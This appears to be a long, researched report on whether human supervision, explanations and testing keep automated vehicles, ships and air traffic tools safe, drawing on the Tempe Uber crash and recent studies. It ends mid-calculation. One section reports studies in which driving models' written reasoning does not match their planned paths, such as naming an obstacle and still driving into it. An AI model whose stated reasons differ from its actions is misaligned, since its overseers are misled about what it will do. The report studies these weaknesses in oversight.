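Secrecy is easiest to justify for the time and place of inspections. A haulier that knows which road the inspectors will be on tomorrow can send its worst lorry another way. The published intervals for ships create a similar problem, because the owner of a low-risk ship that has just passed knows the next routine check is probably two years away. A few random inspections would make it riskier to postpone repairs until then.

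## Does human supervision prevent accidents?

A person supervising a vehicle on the road has to notice an error whenever it happens, perhaps once in several years of work, and react within seconds, whereas an inspector can choose when to look at a lorry. People sometimes manage to catch such errors in time, but they fail too often to be relied on. Supervision works better when people have time, their own source of information and the power to take a system out of use.

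### Why watching a reliable machine is hard

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". When a machine takes over a task because it performs better, the person who checks it still has to handle the hardest cases, but with less practice. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, adds that judging an algorithm's prediction can be harder than making one's own.

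Attention also declines when people watch for something that rarely happens. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a clock hand for occasional double steps, and they began to miss more of them within about half an hour. Automation bias also leads people to fail to act because the system gave no alert, or to follow its advice despite evidence against it. According to Green, training reduces this bias but does not eliminate it. Someone who takes over late must work out what is happening before choosing what to do, and their skills have often faded.

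These problems can get worse as the software gets better, because people detect a smaller share of failures when failures are rare. Suppose software makes ten dangerous errors per million trips and its supervisor misses 20% of them, causing two accidents. If an update halves the errors to five but the supervisor relaxes and misses 50%, accidents rise to 2.5 per million trips.

### The crash in Tempe

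On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself at about 45 mph approached Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. The car hit and killed her. The timeline below is based on the final report by the NTSB, the accident agency, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

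| Seconds before impact | The software | The operator in the driver's seat |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises that a collision is imminent and holds back braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
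| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Its designers had not provided for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Uber delayed emergency braking for a second in case the alarm was false, and expected the operator to handle real emergencies.

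The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had a television programme streaming on her phone throughout the trip. She was looking down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

Uber had also removed safeguards that did not depend on the operator. The Volvo had its own collision warning and emergency braking, but Uber's system switched both off because Volvo's and Uber's radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not handle competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

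About five months before the crash, Uber stopped putting a second operator in each car. A new tablet made it easier to record unusual events, and using one operator per car let the company run more cars. The remaining operator had to both watch the road and record events. Uber had a camera facing the operator but rarely reviewed the recordings.

Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. If a failure this dangerous happened once in 50,000 trips, her chance of encountering it in 73 trips would have been about 1 in 700. She could easily have concluded from experience that watching was unnecessary.

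The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the car. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Prosecutors said in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez was the only person they charged, with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

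### Was the operator a "moral crumple zone"?

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the human operator can take the blame despite having had limited control, which protects the system's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

The criminal case fits this description. Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the operator, Vasquez, might face charges. Vasquez had no say in whether the Volvo's automatic braking stayed on or whether a second person sat beside her. Uber also knew that operators used their phones, because it had caught 18 of them in the 11 months to February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine.

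The claim of limited control is weaker. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article, asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation, but Vasquez only needed to be watching the road, which was her main task. The technology was blamed too, since the NTSB described its faults in detail and Uber changed the software. Vasquez was partly responsible, but she alone received a criminal penalty, although the causes were spread across the company.

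Elish writes that aviation certification treats an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so a failed handover counts as the pilot's failure. The ten seconds that UN Regulation 157 gives drivers to take over could have the same effect. If a driver takes the wheel after four seconds and swerves into another car, the manufacturer can say that its system followed the rules.

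She also describes a case in which operators were not blamed. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses. The accidents became public only after months of inquiries had traced them to the manufacturer's software. This suggests that authorities should examine a system's logs before they publicly blame anyone.

### How quickly can drivers take over?

Many experiments on handovers take place in simulators. In one at Delft University of Technology, reported in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), participants did a memory task while the simulated car drove at 100 km/h. Each took over nine times, and every request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started. This design makes takeovers easy to compare, but participants expect the next request, whereas the owner of a real car may not get one for weeks.

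*Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) comes closer to the boredom of a real journey. Participants watched the road through 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving with nothing else to do. The paper cites earlier research that found such driving makes people sleepier and less ready to take over, and that drivers who respond quickly may still brake abruptly or swerve.

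*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on control transitions. It cites an earlier analysis of 520 sets of results, in which the mean takeover time ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. In one study, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic.

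Ten seconds is therefore enough for most drivers to respond, but averages hide the slow ones. If nine drivers take two seconds and one takes 12, the average is only three. Timing also stops at the driver's first deliberate movement, typically turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way, so it does not show whether the driver understood the traffic.

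Giving drivers more time to take over helps only up to a point. Drivers given too little time tend to overreact, while those who get a request very early may take it for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues suggest that the car should predict how long the driver will need and add a buffer. This could work for a motorway exit that the car knows is coming, but not for a sudden failure.

Takeover experiments also usually include an alarm. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), a study of everyday driving, points out that drivers using assistance systems often intervene without a request from the car. They have to detect the problem themselves, as Vasquez had to. Experiments with alarms therefore probably make this kind of supervision look easier than it is.

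### Watching several machines at once

In 2005, Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Dervon Chang published an experiment in which 36 licensed pilots flew one or two simulated drones while searching for targets and monitoring the drones' systems. Reliable audible alerts and autopilots both improved the pilots' performance, because the tasks interfered with each other less.

The benefit depends on the alerts being reliable. In a 1993 study that the NTSB cites, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people manage several simulated tasks at once, one of which was automated. Participants were poor at noticing automation failures if the automation had been consistently reliable until then. A person responsible for several ships or robotaxis is in a similar position, since alerts make the job possible but also discourage independent checks. Neither experiment tested anything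 like a control room with dozens of vehicles per person, so a company can't use either one to justify its staffing.

### Do people improve on an algorithm's advice?

The largest body of evidence concerns people who work with AI on tasks such as making decisions or writing. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. If scores follow a bell curve, about 64% of the combination's scores would fall below the better performer's average.

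The same researchers found this pattern in 2024, mostly with older kinds of AI. They combined 370 results from 106 experiments and found that people working with AI beat people alone by 0.64, but fell short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the shortfall disappeared in the experiments from 2022 and 2023, which might have suggested that the problem was fading. The 2026 results, from an almost entirely different set of studies, make that less likely.

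The 2024 analysis found that people improved the result when they were better than the AI at the task, and usually made it worse when the AI was better. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. However, results varied greatly between experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such patterns do not prove cause and effect.

These averages are also weak evidence about rare disasters. A supervisor who makes many small decisions slightly worse but prevents one fatal collision could lower the average score and still be worth having. A supervisor could also raise the average but fail to prevent a disaster, because people may follow the AI just when it is badly wrong. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were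 wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 stress human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. His argument runs as follows:

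1. These policies permit authorities to use algorithms on condition that people oversee the decisions.
2. People cannot reliably find and correct an algorithm's errors.
3. The condition therefore makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to adopt without making it safe.
4. When the algorithm causes harm, managers and suppliers can blame the person who was overseeing it.
5. Authorities should therefore have to justify the algorithm, show evidence that the proposed oversight works and obtain public approval before they use it.

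To support the second premise, Green cites a study of police in London, who judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. He also cites evidence that American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants and so detained more people. But many of his examples involve predictions about how people will behave, which a reviewer can't check at the time, whereas a supervisor in a container yard can often check on camera whether the lane is clear.

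Green also acknowledges that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and that people in some experiments did better when they made a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. The second premise is therefore too broad for transport, but it remains plausible wherever supervisors have only the system's output to go on or too little time to look at anything else.

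A 2016 case supports the third premise. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing, partly because they remained free to disagree with it. The AI Act partly answers Green by requiring oversight in addition to other safety measures, but it doesn't specify what share of errors supervisors must catch. The EU's railway safety method comes closer to what Green wants, because it requires a company that relies on a human safeguard to show that the safeguard works.

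The Tempe crash partly supports the fourth premise. Green adds a case from Detroit, where police arrested an innocent man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

The main objection to Green's conclusion is that waiting for proof and public approval could lead to deaths if people with AI usually do better than people alone. But his test would allow any system whose users can show such a benefit, and emergency braking would probably pass easily. The objection is stronger for new systems, which can't produce much evidence until they are used. Limited trials would be a reasonable compromise.

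### Rescue, approval, audit and withdrawal

Green's definition of oversight covers only human judgement at the moment of a particular decision. It leaves out the longer-term supervision that Gaube and colleagues include. The evidence on reaction times and wandering attention has little bearing on that kind of supervision.

The evidence that human supervision prevents accidents is weakest for rescues in real time. Accident reports probably understate how often these succeed, because investigators examine the failures and may never hear of the successes. Before the Tempe crash, another Uber operator took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle in the test car's lane and hit a parked car, but may well have prevented a worse collision. The Lion Air crew who overrode MCAS the day before the first 737 MAX crash saved their aircraft. Nobody can calculate a success rate without knowing how many rescues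 went unreported.

**Approval** gives people more time, but they may still approve out of habit or misjudge the situation, as Waymo's remote assistant did with the school bus in Austin. The experiments on preliminary decisions support the EDPS's proposal that people record their own judgement first.

Auditing does not require quick reactions. Uber could have learned from its recordings that Vasquez was watching her phone, since she had looked down for 26.5 seconds at a stretch on the same section of road about 23 minutes before the crash. Her earlier trips may have shown the same habit, but investigators found no sign that Uber had ever reviewed her recordings. After the crash, the company installed cameras that alert the operator and report to a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

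**Withdrawing a system** can force changes that no individual operator could make. Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the Tempe crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its testing rights a week later. When Uber resumed nine months later, it tested only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. It put two people in each car, left the Volvo's emergency braking on and no longer held back its own system's emergency braking. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision.

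The case for auditing and withdrawal rests on examples such as Tempe, not on controlled trials. Both came only after someone had died there. They would prevent more accidents if companies used them after near misses.

### Fewer crashes with nobody at the wheel

Waymo's robotaxis offer evidence for removing the human driver. Fortune reported in November 2026 that, by the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo puts the difference at 841 crashes, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). The two figures imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo's cars, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. The difference was larger for crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures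 en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026).

An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, a difference of 68%, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The study covered about 50 million miles. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers. The advantage may also vary by place, since Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception.

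Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison between Waymo and human drivers. At the recent US average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human driving would have led to about three deaths over the distance Waymo analysed, so one or two more or fewer would greatly change the result.

Even so, these figures seriously weaken the case for requiring a human driver in every vehicle. That case depends on a driver making the vehicle safer, but on the roads where Waymo operates, its cars injure fewer people without one. Putting someone in the seat only to watch could add little safety, for the reasons the Tempe crash illustrates, and could even cause crashes if that person intervened unnecessarily.

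The figures do not show that another company's cars are as safe, or that Waymo's technology would be as safe on icy roads or in a 40-tonne lorry. They also don't justify less attention from drivers who use assistance systems, because those systems still depend on the driver.

Waymo achieved this record with human supervision. Its cars could send remote staff requests for help, engineers studied the cars' errors, and the company or regulators restricted where the cars drove when problems appeared. The crash rate measures the combined result of the driving software and this supervision, so it can't show how much the remote staff contributed. Researchers would need figures on the requests for help to estimate that, and Waymo has declined to disclose them.

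## Do explanations help the people who supervise?

Supervisors struggle most when they have little time and only the system's output to go on. Designers add explanations so that supervisors have something to check the output against. In transport experiments, explanations have often helped people understand a system or made them more willing to use it, but researchers have rarely shown that explanations improve people's decisions. Experiments in other fields have found that explanations can lead people to follow wrong advice.

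### Four different aims

An explanation can serve four aims, and success at one does not guarantee success at another.

| Aim | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|
| Better decisions | Errors, or the distance people keep between aircraft or ships, with and without the explanation |
| Calibrated trust | How often people accept correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice |
| Faster understanding | Speed and accuracy in answering questions about what the system is doing |
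| Acceptance | The share of advice people follow, and their ratings of agreement or willingness to use the system |

If a ship's software makes 100 recommendations, ten of them wrong, a navigator without explanations might accept 81 of the correct ones and four of the wrong ones. With explanations, the navigator might accept 88 correct ones and eight wrong ones. Acceptance rises from 85% to 96%, and the share of right decisions rises from 87% to 90%. But the navigator also follows twice as many wrong recommendations, any of which could cause a collision, while rejecting a good one may delay the ship by only a few minutes. Researchers can detect this problem only if some of the advice in their experiment is wrong.

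### What the main techniques show

The table shows what a navigator might see when software recommends a turn to the right.

| Technique | What the navigator sees | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | The other vessel's speed counted for 60% of the result and its distance for 30% | Whether a different speed would have changed the advice |
| Saliency map | A bright patch over the part of the camera image that most affected the result | What the software took the object to be |
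| Counterfactual | With a quarter of a mile more room, a smaller turn would be enough | Other changes that would also alter the advice |
| Example cases | Similar past encounters and how they ended | How this encounter differs from them |
| Confidence estimate | A 90% probability that the other vessel is under power | Why the software might be wrong |
| Inherently interpretable model | The actual rule that produced the advice | Little, but the model must be simple enough to follow |
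| Verbal reasons | "Turning right for the tanker ahead" | Whether this sentence played any part in the decision |

SHAP, a common attribution method, measures how much the output changes when an input is added to the calculation, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be added. It can show that speed affected the output without showing whether 12 knots was too fast.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should use inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Such models are practical for many dispatch rules but not yet for recognising pedestrians in camera images.

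### Why 40 degrees and not 20?

In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) built explanations for a ship's collision-avoidance planner. The planner gives each possible manoeuvre a penalty score for objectives such as collision risk, compliance with the collision rules and deviation from the planned course, then picks the manoeuvre with the lowest total.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how an explanation follows from this. A tanker is crossing from the right. The planner adds half a point for each degree of turn, and a risk cost if the ship would pass within one nautical mile of the tanker:

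risk cost = 40 × (1 − closest distance in nautical miles)

| Manoeuvre | Closest distance | Risk cost | Turn cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep course | 0.1 miles | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| Turn 20° right | 0.5 miles | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Turn 40° right | 0.9 miles | 4 | 20 | 24 |

The planner chooses the 40° turn. The software explains why 20° is not enough by finding the objective on which the larger turn improves most on the smaller one. Here that objective is collision risk, so the screen shows that the ship would pass 0.9 miles from the tanker instead of 0.5. Jose and colleagues call this a contrastive explanation because it compares two manoeuvres in the same situation.

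A counterfactual changes the situation instead. If the tanker's path lay a quarter of a mile farther away, the 20° turn would pass at 0.75 miles and cost 10 + 10 = 20. The 40° turn would pass at more than a mile and also cost 20. If the path were any farther away, the planner would choose the smaller turn. So if a navigator's radar shows the tanker half a mile farther away than the software does, the navigator can tell that the large turn is unnecessary and that a sensor may be wrong.

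Both explanations match the planner's real calculation, but neither shows whether the software has identified the other vessel correctly, so the navigator still has to check that by looking.

### Air traffic controllers

In the UK study *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), controllers thought aloud while two programs directed simulated traffic. The display marked the aircraft that each program treated as relevant to a decision, which let the controllers diagnose mistakes. For example, they saw that a rule-based program was needlessly treating one aircraft as a problem because it was catching up with another, at a relative speed of only 12 knots. A more complex program also displayed its full plans, which the controllers found useful but hard to interpret.

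Transparency helped the controllers decide whether to trust the programs, and they often decided not to. Their trust fell when a program repeatedly failed to act early, even when they could see what it was doing. These findings are preliminary and come from observation without a comparison group.

Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, compared two versions of a tool that proposed solutions to conflicts between aircraft. Eleven experts and ten students used it with and without a heat map showing where the aircraft could fly. With the map, recordings of brain activity indicated a lower mental workload. Participants were also more willing to use the tool with the map, but they did not think this version improved their work more than the plain one. In interviews, experts preferred the plain version because the map could clutter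 the screen and hide critical information. Participants considered the map more useful for training than for live traffic.

The largest of these experiments, part of the EU-funded MAHALO project, found no overall benefit from transparency. Westin, Borst and colleagues tested 34 air traffic controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed results from 32 (*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*). Each controller handled 18 short runs in which software proposed a new heading for one of two converging aircraft. The simplest display showed only the proposed heading. A fuller one added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would cause a conflict, and the fullest also explained in words the software's target distance between the aircraft.

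Transparency had no significant overall effect on any of the seven measures, which included acceptance, understanding, workload and response time. If anything, responses became more negative as transparency increased. Westin and colleagues suggest that the extra detail made it easier for controllers to see when the software's planned separation differed from the one they preferred. In one Italian scenario with the fullest display, controllers whose preferences were close to the software's plan typically left the planned separation unchanged. The others changed it by a median of 2.57 nautical miles.

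That result is bad for acceptance but not necessarily for safety, since an explanation should let people disagree with the advice. The experiment can't show whether the controllers were right to disagree, because it compared styles of solving a conflict and included no deliberately wrong advice.

*Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (2025) helps account for the weak demand for explanations during live traffic. It examined 11 goals of air traffic management and found that controllers most clearly need explanations when they have to document a decision. They are less likely to want one when the advice matches their own plan. A replay after the shift may suit them better. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes software with a replay function that lets controllers and instructors step through each conflict and see which strategy the software chose.

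### Navigators

In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) surveyed 66 seafarers and nautical students. Participants judged pictures of close encounters, first alone and then with an assistant that showed how much speed and rudder had influenced its advice. Participants found the assistant easy to understand but seldom changed their plans after seeing it. This is weak evidence about whether the explanation worked, because the assistant was always right and most participants had already chosen correctly. Several feared that junior officers would stop thinking for themselves.

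Jose and colleagues tested their contrastive explanations with four experienced officers, who watched four simulated encounters and accepted 12 of the 16 proposed manoeuvres. The officers said the explanations helped them understand the planning software, but they were unsure whether the explanations gave them enough information to accept or reject a manoeuvre. When two ships approached head-on, three of the four officers rejected the proposal. They wanted to talk to the other crews and agree on a manoeuvre that departed from the collision rules, an option the software could not offer. One officer ignored the explanations in a simple encounter because the path on the screen was clear enough.

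The best evidence that explanations improve situation awareness at sea comes from van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*. They showed 34 navigators 16 traffic situations with four levels of information about a collision-avoidance system. More information improved the navigators' grasp of the situation without adding to their workload. But the navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions when the display included the reasoning behind them.

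Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025), in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, found less consistent gains in a simulator, where extra layers of information did not improve every aspect of situation awareness and participants tended to become passive in their decisions. A supervisor who understands the planned manoeuvre but waits for the system to carry it out may be no better at stopping a bad one.

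### Drivers and passengers

In 2015, Jeamin Koo and colleagues reported testing 64 people in a simulated car that sometimes braked by itself. Messages that only described the action, such as "the car is braking", led to poor driving. Drivers preferred messages that gave the reason, such as "obstacle ahead", and drove better with them. Those who heard both drove most safely but liked the experience less.

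In 2019, Na Du and colleagues studied the timing of explanations with 32 people in a simulated automated car. People trusted the car more when it explained its actions beforehand rather than afterwards, but their anxiety and workload did not differ. The study doesn't show that people would have noticed a mistake. Neither experiment set out to test plausible but wrong explanations.

### When explanations make errors worse, and when they help

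iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports research in which evaluators made better decisions with AI recommendations than without them. Adding a narrative explanation did not improve their decisions further, but it made them more likely to follow the advice, including when it was wrong. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes an August study in Nature Medicine that raised a similar concern. When doctors and laypeople judged medical images, explanations sometimes did more harm than good.

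An explanation can also mislead by drawing attention to the wrong thing. Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) ran a field experiment at a public employment service, where counsellors received predictions of who would stay unemployed for a long time. Some also received SHAP attributions, and in some cases they made worse decisions. The researchers argue that an attribution can distract counsellors from other relevant facts when it contradicts their beliefs. A lorry inspector might be distracted in the same way after seeing that an unexpected factor, such as a company's address, raised the company's risk score.

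By contrast, *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) found that explanations cut experts' median error rate in a manufacturing task to a fifth of what it was with unexplained AI. The results may differ because some explanations are easier to check than others. A product inspector can look at the spot the software marked, but a counsellor can't check a prediction.

In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI, to test whether explanations stopped people from accepting wrong answers. Explanations made little difference in easy mazes. They helped in hard mazes, where following the path marked in the explanation was much quicker than finding one's own way. People therefore seem to check a machine's answer when checking takes much less effort than doing the task themselves.

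A supervisor must also finish checking in the time left. A controller with 70 seconds to decide on a conflict alert might need 40 seconds to work out both aircraft tracks, but only ten to check a line showing where they cross. If the controller spent 30 seconds reading a paragraph of reasons and still had to work out the tracks, that would take all 70 seconds. Mussi and colleagues' "last time to decide" therefore limits explanations as well as actions.

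### Does the explanation match what the model computed?

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the output. Faithfulness is a particular problem for new driving models that take in camera images, describe the scene in text and then plan a path. A passenger who reads "slowing for the pedestrian" will assume the car is braking because of the pedestrian.

A model can learn to produce sentences of this kind from training data that doesn't record anyone's real reasons. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) describes a method that identifies what the car did in a recorded drive, then prompts other AI models to name the feature of the scene that would justify it. The most consistent answer becomes a training example, and it may be plausible even if the driver acted for a different reason.

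Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four such models. They kept the images unchanged, altered the meaning of each model's text and measured how far the planned path moved. To separate meaning from wording, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. The change of meaning with the largest effect moved the path only 19% as far as blanking the cameras did. Two models, AutoVLA and ORION, reacted more to missing text than to text with a different meaning.

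The researchers also checked whether each path ended on the side named in the model's unaltered text. ORION's text named a side too rarely to give a result.

| Model and set of scenes | Scenes in which the text named a side | Path ended on that side |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 202 | 187 (93%) |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 74 | 66 (89%) |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 121 | 59 (49%) |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 155 | 71 (46%) |

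For NVIDIA's two Alpamayo models, the text predicted the side no better than chance. The measure is crude, since a car that moves slightly left on a right-hand bend can still end up to the right. AutoVLA's good score doesn't prove that its text is faithful, because changing the text's meaning hardly changed the path. The text and the path may both follow from the same route instruction.

*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a more dangerous mismatch in Alpamayo-1.5. In simulated scenes with a stationary obstacle in the lane, 58.1% of the model's planned paths ran into the obstacle. The obstacle could almost always be detected from the model's internal data, and the model's text often mentioned it, but the planned distance depended mainly on how fast the car had been going. When the researchers turned a stopped vehicle sideways, the share of texts that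 called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres. Turning the vehicle also changed the image, so this test alone does not isolate the effect of the text. In a separate test, the researchers swapped only the text and again found very little effect on the planned distance.

The text is better evidence of what a model has detected than of what the car will do. When Manalu and colleagues erased an object from the images, the new text no longer mentioned it, but the planned path did not always match that text. A remote assistant who reads "vehicle stopped ahead" can reasonably conclude that the software has detected the vehicle, but still needs to check the planned path to know whether the car will stop.

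### Should testing replace explanation for fast control?

The case for relying on tests is strongest for tasks such as emergency braking, where nobody has time to read an explanation. Unlike a convincing explanation, a track test shows whether a lorry stops before it hits something. In medicine, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that thorough validation gives better grounds for trusting an AI system than current methods of explaining its individual decisions. In driving, long verbal reasoning is also too slow for real-time control, according to *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026).

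Supporters of explanations can reply that nobody can test everything. *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems* (Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem from the viewpoint of DNV, a company that assesses ships. The number of possible encounters grows exponentially with the number of factors that describe them. The collision rules contain phrases such as "ample time" and "good seamanship", which are hard to turn into a pass mark. A software update can also change behaviour that testers have already approved. DNV's answer is more automated simulation, with experienced people checking individual results and investigating strange ones.

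Cercola and colleagues' work supports the case for both testing and explanation. On recorded real drives, only 2.5% of Alpamayo-1.5's planned paths ran into a stationary object, because human drivers rarely get into situations where they must brake hard for one. Simulations designed around that danger exposed the model's failure to avoid such objects. But testing alone could not show whether the model had failed to detect the obstacle or had detected it and driven on. The first fault would call for better perception, and the second for a better link between perception and planning.

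The researchers identified the second fault by examining the model's internal data, and they corrected the planning without retraining the model. When they supplied the obstacle's exact position, the share of paths that ran into it fell from 58.1% to 14.5%. In 24 simulated drives where the car had to brake for a stopped vehicle, collisions fell from 13 to none.

When a vehicle has to react quickly, testing can replace explanations to the driver at the moment of action, but engineers still need explanations to find faults and choose the next tests. EASA's objectives for aviation treat engineers' needs separately from pilots'. Developers also have to explain in the safety case why the tested situations represent the road or sea where the system will operate. If the safety case relies on a model's verbal reasons, they should have to show that changing those reasons changes what the vehicle does.

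## How is a supervision arrangement designed, and who should take part?

Tests can show whether a driverless lorry brakes in time, but its operator must also decide when people should step in and what they need in order to help. Suppose a haulier plans to run 200 driverless lorries between depots, mostly on motorways. Agents in a control room can answer queries sent by the lorries but can't steer them. All the figures for this haulier are invented.

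Gaube and colleagues offer a template for planning a supervision arrangement. The company describes the task and the AI system, then the people, tools and rules that oversee them, and finally how those people monitor, assess risks, decide and intervene. When the researchers filled in the template for a recruitment system, they noticed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The haulier should therefore name one person responsible for each kind of decision.

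### Which decisions can wait for a person?

The haulier can start by listing the decisions that arise on a journey. A decision can safely depend on an agent only if:

time to harm > wait for an agent + time to understand and answer + time for the lorry to act

The haulier should use times from slow cases here, not averages.

| Decision | Time to harm | Time a person needs | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
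| Brake for someone on the road | 2 seconds | Minutes | The lorry |
| Leave the motorway when a tyre loses pressure | 3 minutes | Up to 5 minutes | The lorry |
| Drive through an unusual road closure, after parking safely | Hours | Up to 5 minutes | The agent advises, and the lorry refuses if it detects danger |
| Drive on after a collision, once parked safely | Hours | Up to an hour | A supervisor, after someone has inspected the lorry |
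| Send lorries out before a storm | Hours | 30 minutes | The fleet manager |

The decision about the road closure can wait for an agent only because the lorry has already parked. At 80 km/h, a lorry that detects a closure 300 metres ahead reaches it in under 14 seconds, which is too little time for any agent to respond. Stopping in the traffic lane would not make it safe to wait, since a car could hit the lorry from behind at any moment. The choice of fallback state therefore determines which decisions the haulier can give to people.

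A sensible order of stopping places would be a rest area or exit first, then the hard shoulder, and the traffic lane only if the lorry can't move any farther. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey points out that robotaxi companies assume their vehicles can pull off the road without guidance. The haulier would have to show that its lorries can do this on every stretch of its routes, and avoid any stretch with nowhere for a long lorry to stop.

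In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman rejects the industry's argument that remote assistants play no part in safety because they don't drive. He is right whenever an assistant's wrong answer can make a vehicle move into danger, as the school bus case in Austin suggests. His objection is weaker if the lorry can detect the danger itself and override the advice. The haulier should therefore identify the questions whose answers the lorry can't check, and require a second opinion on those.

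### How many agents does the control room need?

Suppose each lorry asks for help 0.2 times an hour, or once every five hours, and each request takes three minutes:

200 lorries × 0.2 requests per hour × 3/60 hours = 2 agents' worth of work

Two agents would not be enough, because requests come at irregular intervals. Call centres use the Erlang C formula to estimate the chance that a caller has to wait. With *a* as the workload and *c* as the number of agents:

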